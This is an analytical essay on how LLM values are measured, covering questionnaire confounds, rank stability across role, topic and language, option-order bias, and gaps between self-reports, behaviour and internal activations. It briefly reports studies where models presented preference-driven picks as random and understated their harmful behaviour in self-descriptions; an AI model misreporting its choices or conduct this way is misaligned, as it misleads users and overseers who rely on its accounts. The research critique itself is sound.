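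The questionnaires also overlap statistically. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single dimension explained 47% of the differences between models across all 45 questionnaires, and that 32 of the questionnaires correlated with it above 0.5 in absolute value. Models at one end agreed more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. If one model appears less authoritarian, less dominance-seeking and more universalist than another, this dimension might account for much of all three results. But it describes differences between models, so it can't explain why nearly all of them favour fairness.

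Their set of questionnaires included the Gavagai scale, which psychologists use to show that a questionnaire about nothing can look coherent. The Gavagai scale's main factor accounted for about 28% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with about 20% each for right-wing authoritarianism and Schwartz's values, and 34% for social dominance. The comparison is rough because the scales differ in length and number of factors, but coherent answers alone clearly don't show that a scale measures an attitude.

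A fairer comparison between equality and authority would match the statements on social desirability. People could rate how much others would approve of someone who agreed with each statement, and researchers could then compare only equality and authority statements with similar ratings. Three annotators made ratings of this kind for Plisiecki and colleagues and agreed reasonably well. If models still preferred the equality statements in the matched set, social approval would not adequately explain the preference.

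## Whether models keep their order when role, topic and language change

Scores shift with the prompt and don't convert between questionnaires, but models might still keep their order. For example, GPT-4o might support hierarchy more than Gemini does in every setting, even if both models' scores change. This claim about rank is more modest than a claim about level, such as "GPT-4o scores 3.69".

Ranks can survive when levels shift. Suppose the score of model $i$ in condition $l$ is

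$$y_{il} = a_i + c_l + d_{il}$$

where $a_i$ is the model's general level, $c_l$ is the amount by which the condition raises or lowers every model, and $d_{il}$ is an extra shift peculiar to that model in that condition. The gap between models $i$ and $j$ is then $(a_i - a_j) + (d_{il} - d_{jl})$. The common shift $c_l$ drops out, so a topic that adds 0.2 to every score leaves the order alone. Two models trade places only if the difference in their peculiar shifts outweighs the gap between their general levels, which happens easily when they are close together.

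The peer-feedback prompts took GLM from seventh place to first on egalitarianism, so the peculiar shifts can be large. But those prompts told the model that five strangers disagreed with it, which few users do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary changes in the role the model plays, the topic, the language and the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words.

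### Two defensible options in every scenario

GYROval uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from obedient to emancipative values and has four facets: autonomy, choice, equality and voice. The other runs from sacred to secular values, and its facets are agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance. Neither dimension has a facet for fatalism. The emancipative dimension measures many of the same attitudes as the SWQ but groups them differently. An egalitarian who wants every worker to have a vote and an individualist who wants every worker to set their own hours could both score high on it.

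Each item is a short scenario with two defensible options. The format and the seven topics come from *CDEval* (2023), an earlier test based on Hofstede's dimensions. This invented item would belong to the topic of work, the facet of voice and the role of agent.

> A bakery has to shorten its opening hours. You run the staff schedule for the owner and must send out the new one today.
>
> Option 1: Send the schedule the owner drafted.
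>
> Option 2: Ask the staff which hours they would give up, then settle the schedule.

Option 2 counts towards the emancipative end because it gives the staff a voice. A model's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its answers that fall on the counted side. In the other three roles, the model advises someone, chooses on someone's behalf, or judges what someone else has done.

Seven topics, four roles and eight facets make 224 combinations, with one scenario for each. Each role therefore has its own 56 scenarios, 28 per axis, and each topic has 16 per axis. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the tested models, wrote the scenarios. Three experts accepted 91 scenarios from a first batch, and these served as examples for the rest.

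Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times in English at temperature 0, the least random setting. A typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time, so the repeats added little, and each model effectively provided 224 observations rather than several thousand. Eleven of the models also answered the scenarios in Russian translation, and then again in English at the temperature their vendor recommends.

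### Kendall's W

Kendall's W summarises how far several rankings of the same objects agree. Here the objects are models, and each role, topic, language or temperature supplies one ranking. With $m$ rankings of $n$ models and no ties,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i - \bar R\right)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. If the rankings agree, one model collects all the firsts and another all the lasts, so the sums spread out and $S$ is large. The denominator scales the result so that perfect agreement gives 1.

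Suppose four invented models take these places in three roles.

| Model | As adviser | As agent | As judge | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5, so $S$ = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35. With $m$ = 3 and $n$ = 4, W is 12 × 35 / (9 × 60), or 0.78. Model D is last in all three rankings, while the order of the other three models changes.

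W has a simple relation to the average rank correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs of rankings:

$$W = \frac{1 + (m-1)\,\bar\rho}{m}$$

When m rankings are unrelated, their correlation averages zero and W averages $1/m$, which is 0.5 for two rankings and 0.25 for four. With two rankings, exact opposites give every model the same rank sum and a W of 0, identical rankings give a W of 1, and unrelated rankings fall halfway between on average. With four unrelated rankings, each model's high and low places partly cancel, so the sums are closer together and W is lower. A W of 0.51 is therefore no better than chance for two languages but well above chance for four roles.

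### How far the order held

The table compares W with the value expected by chance and with the highest value the design could be expected to produce. Didenko and colleagues report these highest values as rank correlations, which are converted to W here.

| What changes | Axis | W | Chance | Ceiling | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4 roles, 20 models) | Emancipative | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
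| Role | Secular | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Topic (7 topics, 20 models) | Emancipative | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Topic | Secular | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Language (2 languages, 11 models) | Emancipative | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Language | Secular | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Temperature (2 settings, 11 models) | Emancipative | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Temperature | Secular | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

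The ceiling is below 1 for role and topic because each role and topic has different scenarios. Even a model with steady values would score a little higher on one set of 28 scenarios than on another, and this alone changes the order of models with close scores. To estimate the effect, Didenko and colleagues swapped matched scenarios between roles or topics hundreds of times and recalculated the agreement. The language and temperature tests reuse the same scenarios, and the answers hardly vary between runs, so their ceiling is 1.

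Every W in the table is higher than 95% of the values that random rankings would produce. Changing the temperature hardly affects the order. Changing the role disturbs it most, and the average rank correlation on the secular axis is then only 62% of its ceiling. The result for topic on the secular axis is compatible with complete stability, but this is weak evidence because, with 16 scenarios per topic, even the rankings of perfectly stable models would be expected to correlate at only 0.44.

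Some of the results above chance are also uncertain. When Didenko and colleagues redrew the scenarios at random to test how much W depends on them, the lower limit for role on the secular axis was 0.35, just under the 0.37 that separates agreement from chance. The lower limits for language, 0.72 and 0.67, were under their threshold of 0.76. Redrawing scenarios adds noise and tends to lower W, so these limits are pessimistic, but they are still a reason not to expect exactly the same agreement from another 224 scenarios.

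### Shifting scores and changing places

Although the models' ranking was stable, their scores varied widely with role and topic. Averaged over all models and both axes, the counted option's share was 57% when the model acted as an agent, 62% when it chose on someone's behalf, 67% when it gave advice and 80% when it judged another person's behaviour. By topic, the share ranged from 55% in science to 76% in family life. A model's score therefore means little unless readers know the mix of roles and topics that produced it.

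Didenko and colleagues conclude that models are more emancipative as judges than as agents. But the figures combine both axes, so some of the difference could come from more secular answers. It could also come from the scenarios, because the judge and agent roles never share a dilemma. A gap of 22 points between two sets of 56 scenarios is larger than chance would usually produce, but Gemini may have written the options differently when the task was to judge. Putting the same bakery dilemma in all four roles would separate the effect of the role from that of the scenario.

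The top and bottom of the rankings changed little across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and GPT-5 and Sonar Pro stayed in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. In the middle, T-lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th place on the emancipative axis, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the secular one.

Much of this movement is due to small gaps between the models' scores. The twenty models' overall scores run from 0.55 to 0.84, so models next to each other in the ranking are on average 0.015 apart, or about three scenarios in 224. Within one role and axis, a single changed answer moves a score by 0.036. T-lite's combined score on the two axes rose from 0.57 as adviser to 0.70 as agent, while the average model's fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

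Some models changed much more between roles than others. On the emancipative axis, the difference between a model's highest and lowest role was 0.07 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. Didenko and colleagues treat this sensitivity as an intrinsic property of each model. Part of the difference is noise, because a model with the same underlying rate of 65% in all four roles would show a difference of about 0.19 on average by chance, given 28 independent scenarios per role. But the differences on the two axes correlate at about 0.5 across the models (calculated from the published ranges), so some models do seem more sensitive to role than others. One axis is not enough to judge a model's sensitivity, since DeepSeek's difference on the secular axis was 0.36.

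### A preference for the second option

The order of the two options never changed in the main test. Didenko and colleagues used a word-based rule to identify which option counted as emancipative or secular, and the rule gave a result for 141 items. That option came second in 129 of them (91.5%). A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look emancipative and secular regardless of what the items describe.

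This could produce stable ranks even among models with identical values. Suppose three models each prefer the counted option in 50% of scenarios as an agent and 70% as a judge, but each gives a fixed share of its answers to the second option regardless of its preference.

| Answers decided by position | Agent, fixed order | Judge, fixed order | Agent, both orders | Judge, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
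| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

When the answer options stay in a fixed order, scores shift with the role but the models rank the same in both roles, so W is 1. This is a purer form of the pattern Didenko and colleagues report, yet none of it reflects a difference in values. Presenting every item in both orders removes the false lead and shows how often a model changes its answer when the options are swapped. Some distortion remains, because position then pulls scores towards 0.5.

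In each role, the share of second options chosen is within 0.006 of the share of counted options. This is closer than one would expect if the counted option came first in a dozen or more items. Either the word-based rule misread those items or the scoring treated the second option as the counted one throughout, and the published figures don't show which.

Second options are also longer than first options, averaging 73 characters against 68, and contain nearly twice as many hedging words. A preference for longer or more cautious answers would therefore raise the score, as a preference for the second position would. Translation and a change of temperature leave position, length and hedging in place, so the high agreement in those tests can't rule out any of them as the cause.

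Didenko and colleagues fixed the order of the options because a pilot with both orders had found no substantial effect, but they have no record of how many items or models the pilot covered. They plan to retest some of the models with both orders. The role results are some evidence that option position doesn't fully explain the answers, because a constant preference for second options would not move T-lite from 19th place to 4th when the role changed.

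Two other features of the test affect the agreement. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios with usable data for both, so the test effectively compared 19 models, and ten in the Russian comparison. The test also used a single prompt template for every model, although rewording prompts can change the order of models on other tests. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which W fell below 0.55 across prompt templates for 10 of 25 tasks.

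No people answered the scenarios either, so it is unknown whether the 29-point gap between the top and bottom models is large by human standards.

### The same agreement, two verdicts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found similar agreement between rankings but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked nine models to write about 100 topics in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and a neutral request. Automatic classifiers scored the texts on 11 traits, such as joy and openness. W averaged 0.66 across the traits and ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise.

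With five contexts, the W expected by chance is 0.2. An average W of 0.66 means a rank correlation of about 0.58, which is between the two correlations for role in GYROval, 0.65 and 0.35. The order is partly stable, so both papers' conclusions can be true. Trhlik and colleagues compared their result with perfect agreement and concluded that no ranking of the models holds in every context, while Didenko and colleagues compared theirs mainly with chance and concluded that the order survives.

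Rank agreement also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Trhlik and colleagues' models were nearly indistinguishable, with a typical score only 0.3 percentage points from that of a fixed reference text, so tiny changes could reorder them. The wider spread in GYROval makes rank agreement easier, and adding a few extreme models to any set would raise W without making the order of the others more stable. The nine SWQ models lie within 0.25 points of one another on hierarchy, so their order there could probably change easily.

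In their main experiments, Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between pairs of countries or outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. About 80% of the choices between countries stayed the same when the order was reversed. The writing task mattered more than the wording. Changing the task significantly shifted Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for a paraphrase and 5% for a change of temperature.

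Each model nevertheless ranked 50 outcomes, from receiving money to nuclear war, in nearly the same order in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96. Didenko and colleagues cite this as support for their own result, but it concerns the order of outcomes within one model. Even if every model ranked nuclear war last in every context, the order of the models by how much they value equality could keep changing. The SWQ scores showed the same contrast under peer feedback.

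Trhlik and colleagues also found that all five models leaned more towards richer countries under the neutral request than on average across contexts, so that request was not a neutral baseline. The basic SWQ prompt, under which a model only rates a statement, is likewise one context among many.

### When language matters more than the model

Giving GYROval in Russian moved scores by only about 0.03 on average on each axis. Ten of the eleven models shifted towards the emancipative end, but no individual model's shift was significant when each scenario was counted once and the results were corrected for the number of tests. The models with the largest shifts came from both Russia and China, so familiarity with Russian isn't an obvious explanation.

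In an earlier study, published in 2025, Didenko and colleagues gave six models short questions on Hofstede's dimensions in five languages and got a very different result. A single model's answers often differed more between languages than different models' answers did in the same language. The researchers now suggest that scenarios make models less sensitive to language than bare attitude questions do. That may be right, but the framework, the models and the number of languages also changed between the studies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scenarios.

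The results may also be less contradictory than they seem. Language can affect scores more than the choice of model does without changing how the models rank, provided it shifts all their scores together. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found shifts of roughly that kind in *Clash of Languages*. Eleven models wrote supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, a classifier learned to distinguish the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them.

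Terms involving language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and terms involving the model for 12%. The models largely shared the same pattern, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh's with a correlation of 0.61. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so subtracting a fixed amount for each language would not correct it. Amayuelas and colleagues didn't rank the models, and they used a single translation, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the languages and how much from the phrases chosen.

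They estimate that, after correction for sampling noise, changing the language typically moved the neutral point by 0.28. Swapping one near-synonym in the prompt, such as "about" for "regarding", moved it by 0.16, and changing the model moved it by 0.09. GYROval has no rewording test, but if value scenarios behaved the same way, rewording could change a score by more than the typical difference between models.

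Not every study finds a strong language effect. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts on Hofstede's dimensions and found no significant difference for most models and dimensions. DeepSeek was an exception on power distance, the dimension closest to hierarchy. The study may have used too few statements to detect other differences, so it is weaker evidence of stability than GYROval's direct comparison of ranks.

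### What a fair comparison between models requires

The models need to answer the same items in the same mix of roles and topics. Otherwise a model tested mainly as a judge will look more emancipative than one tested mainly as an agent. To measure the effect of role, researchers should present each dilemma in every role instead of writing new dilemmas for each role.

Each item should appear in both option orders. With a fixed budget, asking an item again with the options reversed is more useful than repeating the identical prompt, particularly at temperature 0, where GYROval's 30 runs gave little more information than one. Each item also needs several wordings for the same reason, and a comparison between languages needs at least two independent translations. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias tests, warns that near-deterministic settings can hide the variation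 in a model's answers while making those answers more sensitive to the prompt.

The tasks should resemble the use that the comparison is meant to inform. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size showed the least bias on all three abstract tests, but it was seldom the least biased when the models wrote things like bedtime stories or language exercises. A ranking from rating scales or forced choices may also hold only for that format.

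The number of items limits how small a difference a test can detect. According to a calculation that Didenko and colleagues cite, reliably detecting a difference of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale takes about 1,000 items. GYROval has 224, so ranking models from 1st to 20th implies more precision than the test has. A report would be more informative if it showed how often one model scores above another across all the roles, topics, wordings and option orders, and treated pairs that keep swapping places as tied. Models that give identical answers should count as one.

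The SWQ meets the first of these requirements. It also has more statements per worldview than GYROval has per axis, and its graded scale records more than a choice between two options. Running it with several wordings and a few everyday roles would show whether GPT-4o scores higher than Gemini on hierarchy because the models differ or because of the prompt.

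## Whether stated attitudes match choices, written answers and internal states

Even if models ranked in the same order in every role and language, their scores might not predict their behavior. A score has criterion validity if it predicts a relevant outcome outside the questionnaire. For example, a model that scores high on egalitarianism should divide work or money more evenly than a low-scoring model when both are free to choose. Li and colleagues did not measure such outcomes, so the evidence has to come from studies that used other questionnaires and tasks.

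### One situation in three formats

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations. Twenty of the configurations were tuned to follow instructions or chat, and 15 were base models without that tuning. The situations came from four existing collections: 104 social situations from Value Portrait, 3,000 dilemmas about AI risk, 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 680 moral choices. Each situation has two ready-made responses, except those from Value Portrait, which have five. Every configuration answered in three formats.

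1. **Rating.** The model sees one ready-made response at a time and picks one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
2. **Choice.** The model sees two responses and picks one, then sees them again in the opposite order.
3. **Free answer.** The model sees only the situation and writes briefly what should be done and why.

GLM-4.7 Flash favored different answers to one Value Portrait situation, which seems to involve a divorce, when it rated responses, chose between them and wrote its own. It gave its highest rating, 4.5 out of 6, to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose, it preferred a different response to each of the four others, in both orders. Its free answer recommended getting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources. A reader might conclude from the ratings that the model cares about growth,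 and from the free answer that it cares about security.

### How well ratings predict choices

To see how typical this is, Chetvergov and colleagues checked whether models choose the responses they rate more highly. Each pair scores 1 if the model chose the higher-rated response, 0 if it chose the lower-rated one, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. The effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b=1}^{4}\left(\bar{s}_b - 0.5\right)$$

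where $\bar{s}_b$ is the average score in collection $b$. If ratings had nothing to do with choices, $\Delta$ would be about zero.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to calculate the effect, and 10 passed all the study's checks. The checks required at least 80% valid answers in every collection, statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a consistent direction across collections. The median effect for the 10 was 0.23, so a typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half.

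The other seven also had significant effects that were positive in all four collections, so they must have failed because too many of their answers were unusable. Ratings therefore seem to predict choices in most models that can follow the answer format. However, the ratings and choices are based on the same ready-made texts, so a model that favors long or cautious responses would rate them highly and choose them, whatever values they express.

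The order of the options also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second.

### From ratings to free answers

To compare free answers with ratings, Chetvergov and colleagues used an automatic scorer to estimate how far each ready-made response and free answer supports or opposes each of Schwartz's ten values. They then ranked the values for each configuration and format. The questionnaire in the last row is Schwartz's 40-item version.

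| Formats compared | Median rank correlation | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | 17 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 | 17 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 | 17 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 | 14 |

Didenko and colleagues cite the last figure as a reason not to combine results from different formats. It can be so much lower than 0.43 because the ratings and free answers concern the same situations, while the questionnaire items match none of them. If many of the situations call for safety or kindness, both the ratings and the free answers will favor those values, whatever the model's general priorities.

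The same automatic scorer assigned values to the ready-made responses and the free answers, so its quirks could make those two profiles more alike. The questionnaire uses a separate scoring key, and its profile is noisier because it has only about four items per value, each answered once. Correlations across ten values are also imprecise. Even if two rankings were unrelated, their correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.33.

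The 0.04 figure is still the more relevant one for a worldview profile, which uses general statements to predict how a model will respond in particular situations.

Chetvergov and colleagues also corrected for the values that the situations tend to favour in general. They measured how similar the values in a model's ratings and free answers were for the same situation, then subtracted the similarity for randomly paired situations from the same collection. The median difference was only 0.07, on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. For ratings and choices it was about 0.67 (calculated from the published results), partly because those formats reuse the same texts.

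The scorer may have missed some of the agreement, since it found no value in nearly half the free answers. No configuration met the study's coverage requirement for these comparisons, so they are only descriptive. The task is also difficult for people, as three annotators who labelled the values in 200 free answers agreed only moderately.

The free answers were consistent with the models' later choices, though. When models had to choose between their own answer and a ready-made response, all 17 configurations that passed the checks preferred their own, with a median preference of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the ready-made response) to 1 (always their own). This consistency could come from style as much as from values, because a model's own answer is in its own phrasing.

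### Autonomy, authority and equality in practice

Two other studies tested attitudes closer to those in the SWQ. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The users in the prompts came from ten countries, and another language model scored the 840 replies from 1 to 5.

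Support for autonomy averaged 4.64 for GPT-5.4, 4.62 for Claude and 4.37 for Gemini. Across the three models, deference to authority averaged 3.15 and family orientation 2.77. These averages fit the SWQ pattern, in which individualism scores well above the midpoint and hierarchy scores closer to it.

The dilemmas may have encouraged this result. Most come from someone who wants to break away, although Jeripity Venkata describes them as symmetric. One student hates the degree their parents chose, is failing it and feels "suffocated every day". A model that simply supports what the user seems to want would score high on autonomy.

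The audit's main finding is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the World Values Survey scores for the users' countries. That figure is unreliable because the survey scores behind it look wrong. India's score on women's careers is 2.08 in the text but 1.00 in the appendix. China scores 1.00 on authority and Mexico 5.00, which under the stated formula would mean that every respondent within each country gave the same extreme answer. The scores for autonomy and deference don't depend on these figures.

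The advice was more individualist than the survey scores in the dilemmas about questioning a doctor and defying parents over a career, but more deferential in the one about challenging a manager. Errors in the survey scores can't explain this difference between the dilemmas, because all three use the same scores.

On equality, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how models allocate a scarce resource. Each model distributes work, which counts as a benefit, among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. Giving every task to the strongest of these smaller models produces more correct answers for the cost, but leaves the others without work.

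Shi and colleagues measured fairness as $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j - x_k|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of tasks recipient $j$ received, $\bar{x}$ is the average number and $n$ is 12. Equal shares give a fairness of 1. If six recipients shared all the work equally and the other six got none, fairness would be 0.5.

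| Allocator | Fairness |
|---|---|
| Rule that favours whoever has had the least work | 0.96 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 |
| Most equal model (Kimi K2) | 0.64 |
| Average of the 20 models | 0.50 |
| Least equal model (GPT-5 High) | 0.42 |
| Rule that favours the most efficient recipients | 0.25 |

All 20 models distributed work less equally than random assignment did, including the two with the highest egalitarianism scores on the SWQ, versions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

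This doesn't prove that their questionnaire answers were misleading. Someone can favour fair pay and still give the hardest mathematics problems to the people who can solve them, especially when the recipients are programs with no living expenses. The allocator also saw a public ability rating for each recipient, which may have prompted it to allocate by ability. The behaviour was also easy to change, since threats or temptations in the prompt could make the allocations fairer.

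Shi and colleagues did not give the models a questionnaire, so the benchmark can't show whether the models that agree most with egalitarian statements also share work most equally. Those models could do so even if every model shared work less equally than a lottery would.

### Weak correlations between stated values and actions

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with the same models' ratings of actions in short scenes. In one scene, used for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in. The model separately rates preparing a room and looking for an assisted living facility, but it doesn't take either action. The scene is also ambiguous, because someone might look for a facility out of concern for their parents.

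Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, came closer to measuring behaviour. Models played fictional characters, who answered the Schwartz questionnaire and also decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters who valued benevolence and universalism tended to give more, and those who valued power and achievement tended to give less. This comparison mainly tests whether a model plays a character consistently.

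*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the broadest comparison between models. It measured five traits by having the models rate statements about typical assistant behaviour, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same traits.

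| Study | What was compared | Correlation across | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Survey answers and ratings of actions | Survey questions, within one model | Mostly 0.1–0.3; about 0.4 for some Qwen models; none or negative for some others |
| Kovač and colleagues | Questionnaire values and donations | Characters played by one model | Below 0.3 |
| Contreras | Self-descriptions and human-rated replies | 25 models | 0.09 on average over five traits |

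The correlation across models matters most for comparing worldview profiles. A questionnaire might predict which of its options a model prefers but not which of two models is more egalitarian.

Of the five traits, only verbosity had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and it was not statistically significant. Guardedness, which humans rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. None of the five traits is a worldview, so the result is a reason for caution about self-descriptions in general but does not directly test the SWQ.

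*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models' self-reports with the advice they gave. It turned each of 155 questionnaire statements into up to 16 dilemmas. Some of the statements were about assertiveness, including challenging authority. Here too, the self-reports predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended impulsive actions.

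The way researchers ask may partly explain why models' self-reports match their behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation with behaviour was 0.04 when models described their own behaviour directly and 0.22 when they chose between two situations. In the direct self-reports, models tended to understate their harmful behaviour.

Models' stated preferences sometimes predict their behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then, in separate conversations, asked them to pick randomly between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, while mostly presenting the picks as random. The stated preference and the choice in this study concern the same activity, whereas a worldview score has to predict particular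 acts from much more general statements.

### Single acts and averages

People's attitudes also predict single acts only weakly, so it may be unfair to expect more of models. Someone who cares about poverty might walk past a beggar because she is late for a train. The effects of such circumstances tend to cancel out over many acts, so an attitude should predict average behavior better.

Suppose a score has a correlation of $r_1$ with any single act, and the acts have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ with one another. The score's correlation with the average of $k$ acts is then

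$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}}$$

if all the acts vary equally. The table uses $\bar\rho = 0.1$.

| Acts averaged | If the correlation with one act is 0.20 | If the correlation with one act is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

Averaging can therefore turn a weak correlation into a useful one, but it can do little to raise one near zero. The average also has to cover different kinds of acts, and Kovač and colleagues averaged only one kind, donations to many beggars. Even in the most stable model, the characters' donations correlated at only 0.31 between conversation topics, which left little consistent behaviour for their values to predict.

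Contreras came closer to a fair test, because each model's behaviour score averages a median of 37 human ratings of its replies to varied prompts. These scores are still imperfectly reliable, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The average correlation was 0.09. After correction for unreliability, four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26, so averaging too few ratings is unlikely to explain the gap between self-reports and behaviour.

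Nobody seems to have tested whether models' questionnaire scores on the four worldviews match their behavior in tasks. Such a test would start with a balanced version of the SWQ, and each model would then do at least 20 varied tasks per worldview. A hierarchy task might be deciding who can edit a shared budget. People who don't know the questionnaire scores would rate the results.

Before comparing questionnaire scores with behavior, researchers should check whether models that act hierarchically in half the tasks also do so in the other half. Otherwise, there is no general disposition for a questionnaire to predict. If the halves agree, the hierarchy score should predict behavior in the hierarchy tasks better than the other three scores do. With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 unrelated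 models.

### Reading and altering a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for values in a model's internal calculations. They usually do this in three steps.

1. **Record.** The model reads a scenario, and the researcher saves its activations, the long lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Call one such list $h$.
2. **Predict.** The researcher trains a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the model's choice from $h$. A linear probe calculates $w\cdot h + b$ and predicts one option if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The test uses scenarios left out of the training.
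3. **Alter.** The researcher subtracts the average activations for one choice from those for the other, which gives a direction $v$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ during a new run shows whether the choice changes.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the choice. If altering them changes the choice, the output also depends on them.

Didenko and colleagues did this with five small open-weight models, one of them a control, using scenarios from their forced-choice test. The table gives the results for the other four models. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing each model's more common choice.

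| Model and axis | Probe accuracy | Baseline | Choices changed by altering activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, emancipative | 97% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B, secular | 93% | 63% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B, emancipative | 68% | 52% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B, secular | 72% | 55% | 100% |
| A-vibe, emancipative | 78% | 55% | 88% |
| A-vibe, secular | 72% | 52% | 96% |
| T-lite, emancipative | 95% | 63% | 91% |
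| T-lite, secular | 93% | 53% | 76% |

The probes beat the baseline in every case, but each was trained and tested on only 60 scenarios. Gemma's 97% accuracy on the emancipative axis is only four scenarios above the baseline. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Didenko and colleagues used the same scenarios to choose each model's best layer and to measure its accuracy.

A bigger problem is that the emancipative or secular option nearly always came second. A probe could have predicted "second option" without detecting anything about values, and altering the activations could have pushed the model towards the second option. In three of the four models, the alteration worked about equally well at every depth, even at the start of the network, before the model has processed much of the scenario. This result fits a push towards the second option at least as well as it fits a change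 in values.

Some useful controls are missing. Didenko and colleagues set aside 40 scenarios on which all the models agreed but did not analyse the models' activations on them. They also report no comparison with a random direction of the same size, which would show whether any large disturbance changes choices.

Chetvergov and colleagues presented the options in both orders and compared how well activations from the end of the prompt and from the answer predicted a model's choices. For instruction-tuned models, median accuracy rose from 0.73 with the prompt activations to 0.77 with the answer activations, where guessing would give 0.50. For choices between a model's own answer and a ready-made one, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64. The increase is expected, because the later activations include the answer the model has just given. Some choices were partly predictable before the model wrote anything,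 but that could reflect how it read the particular scenario.

Probes trained on choices in one collection of situations also failed on the others, scoring 0.12 below a baseline with shuffled labels. Probes for ratings transferred well. The activations seem to contain something general about endorsement, but it might only be how acceptable a response sounds.

Decoding a choice is therefore not enough to show a lasting worldview, because the decoded signal may reflect only what the model is about to choose. Researchers can change a choice by altering the activations, but this does not show that the model normally uses the same direction to make it, as Didenko and colleagues acknowledge.

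Better evidence would come from finding a direction in the model's activations using one set of choices about authority, with the options shown in both orders, then testing the same direction on different tasks. Strengthening it should make the model's advice and the rules it writes more hierarchical without changing its answers to arithmetic questions. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount should not make the advice or rules more hierarchical.
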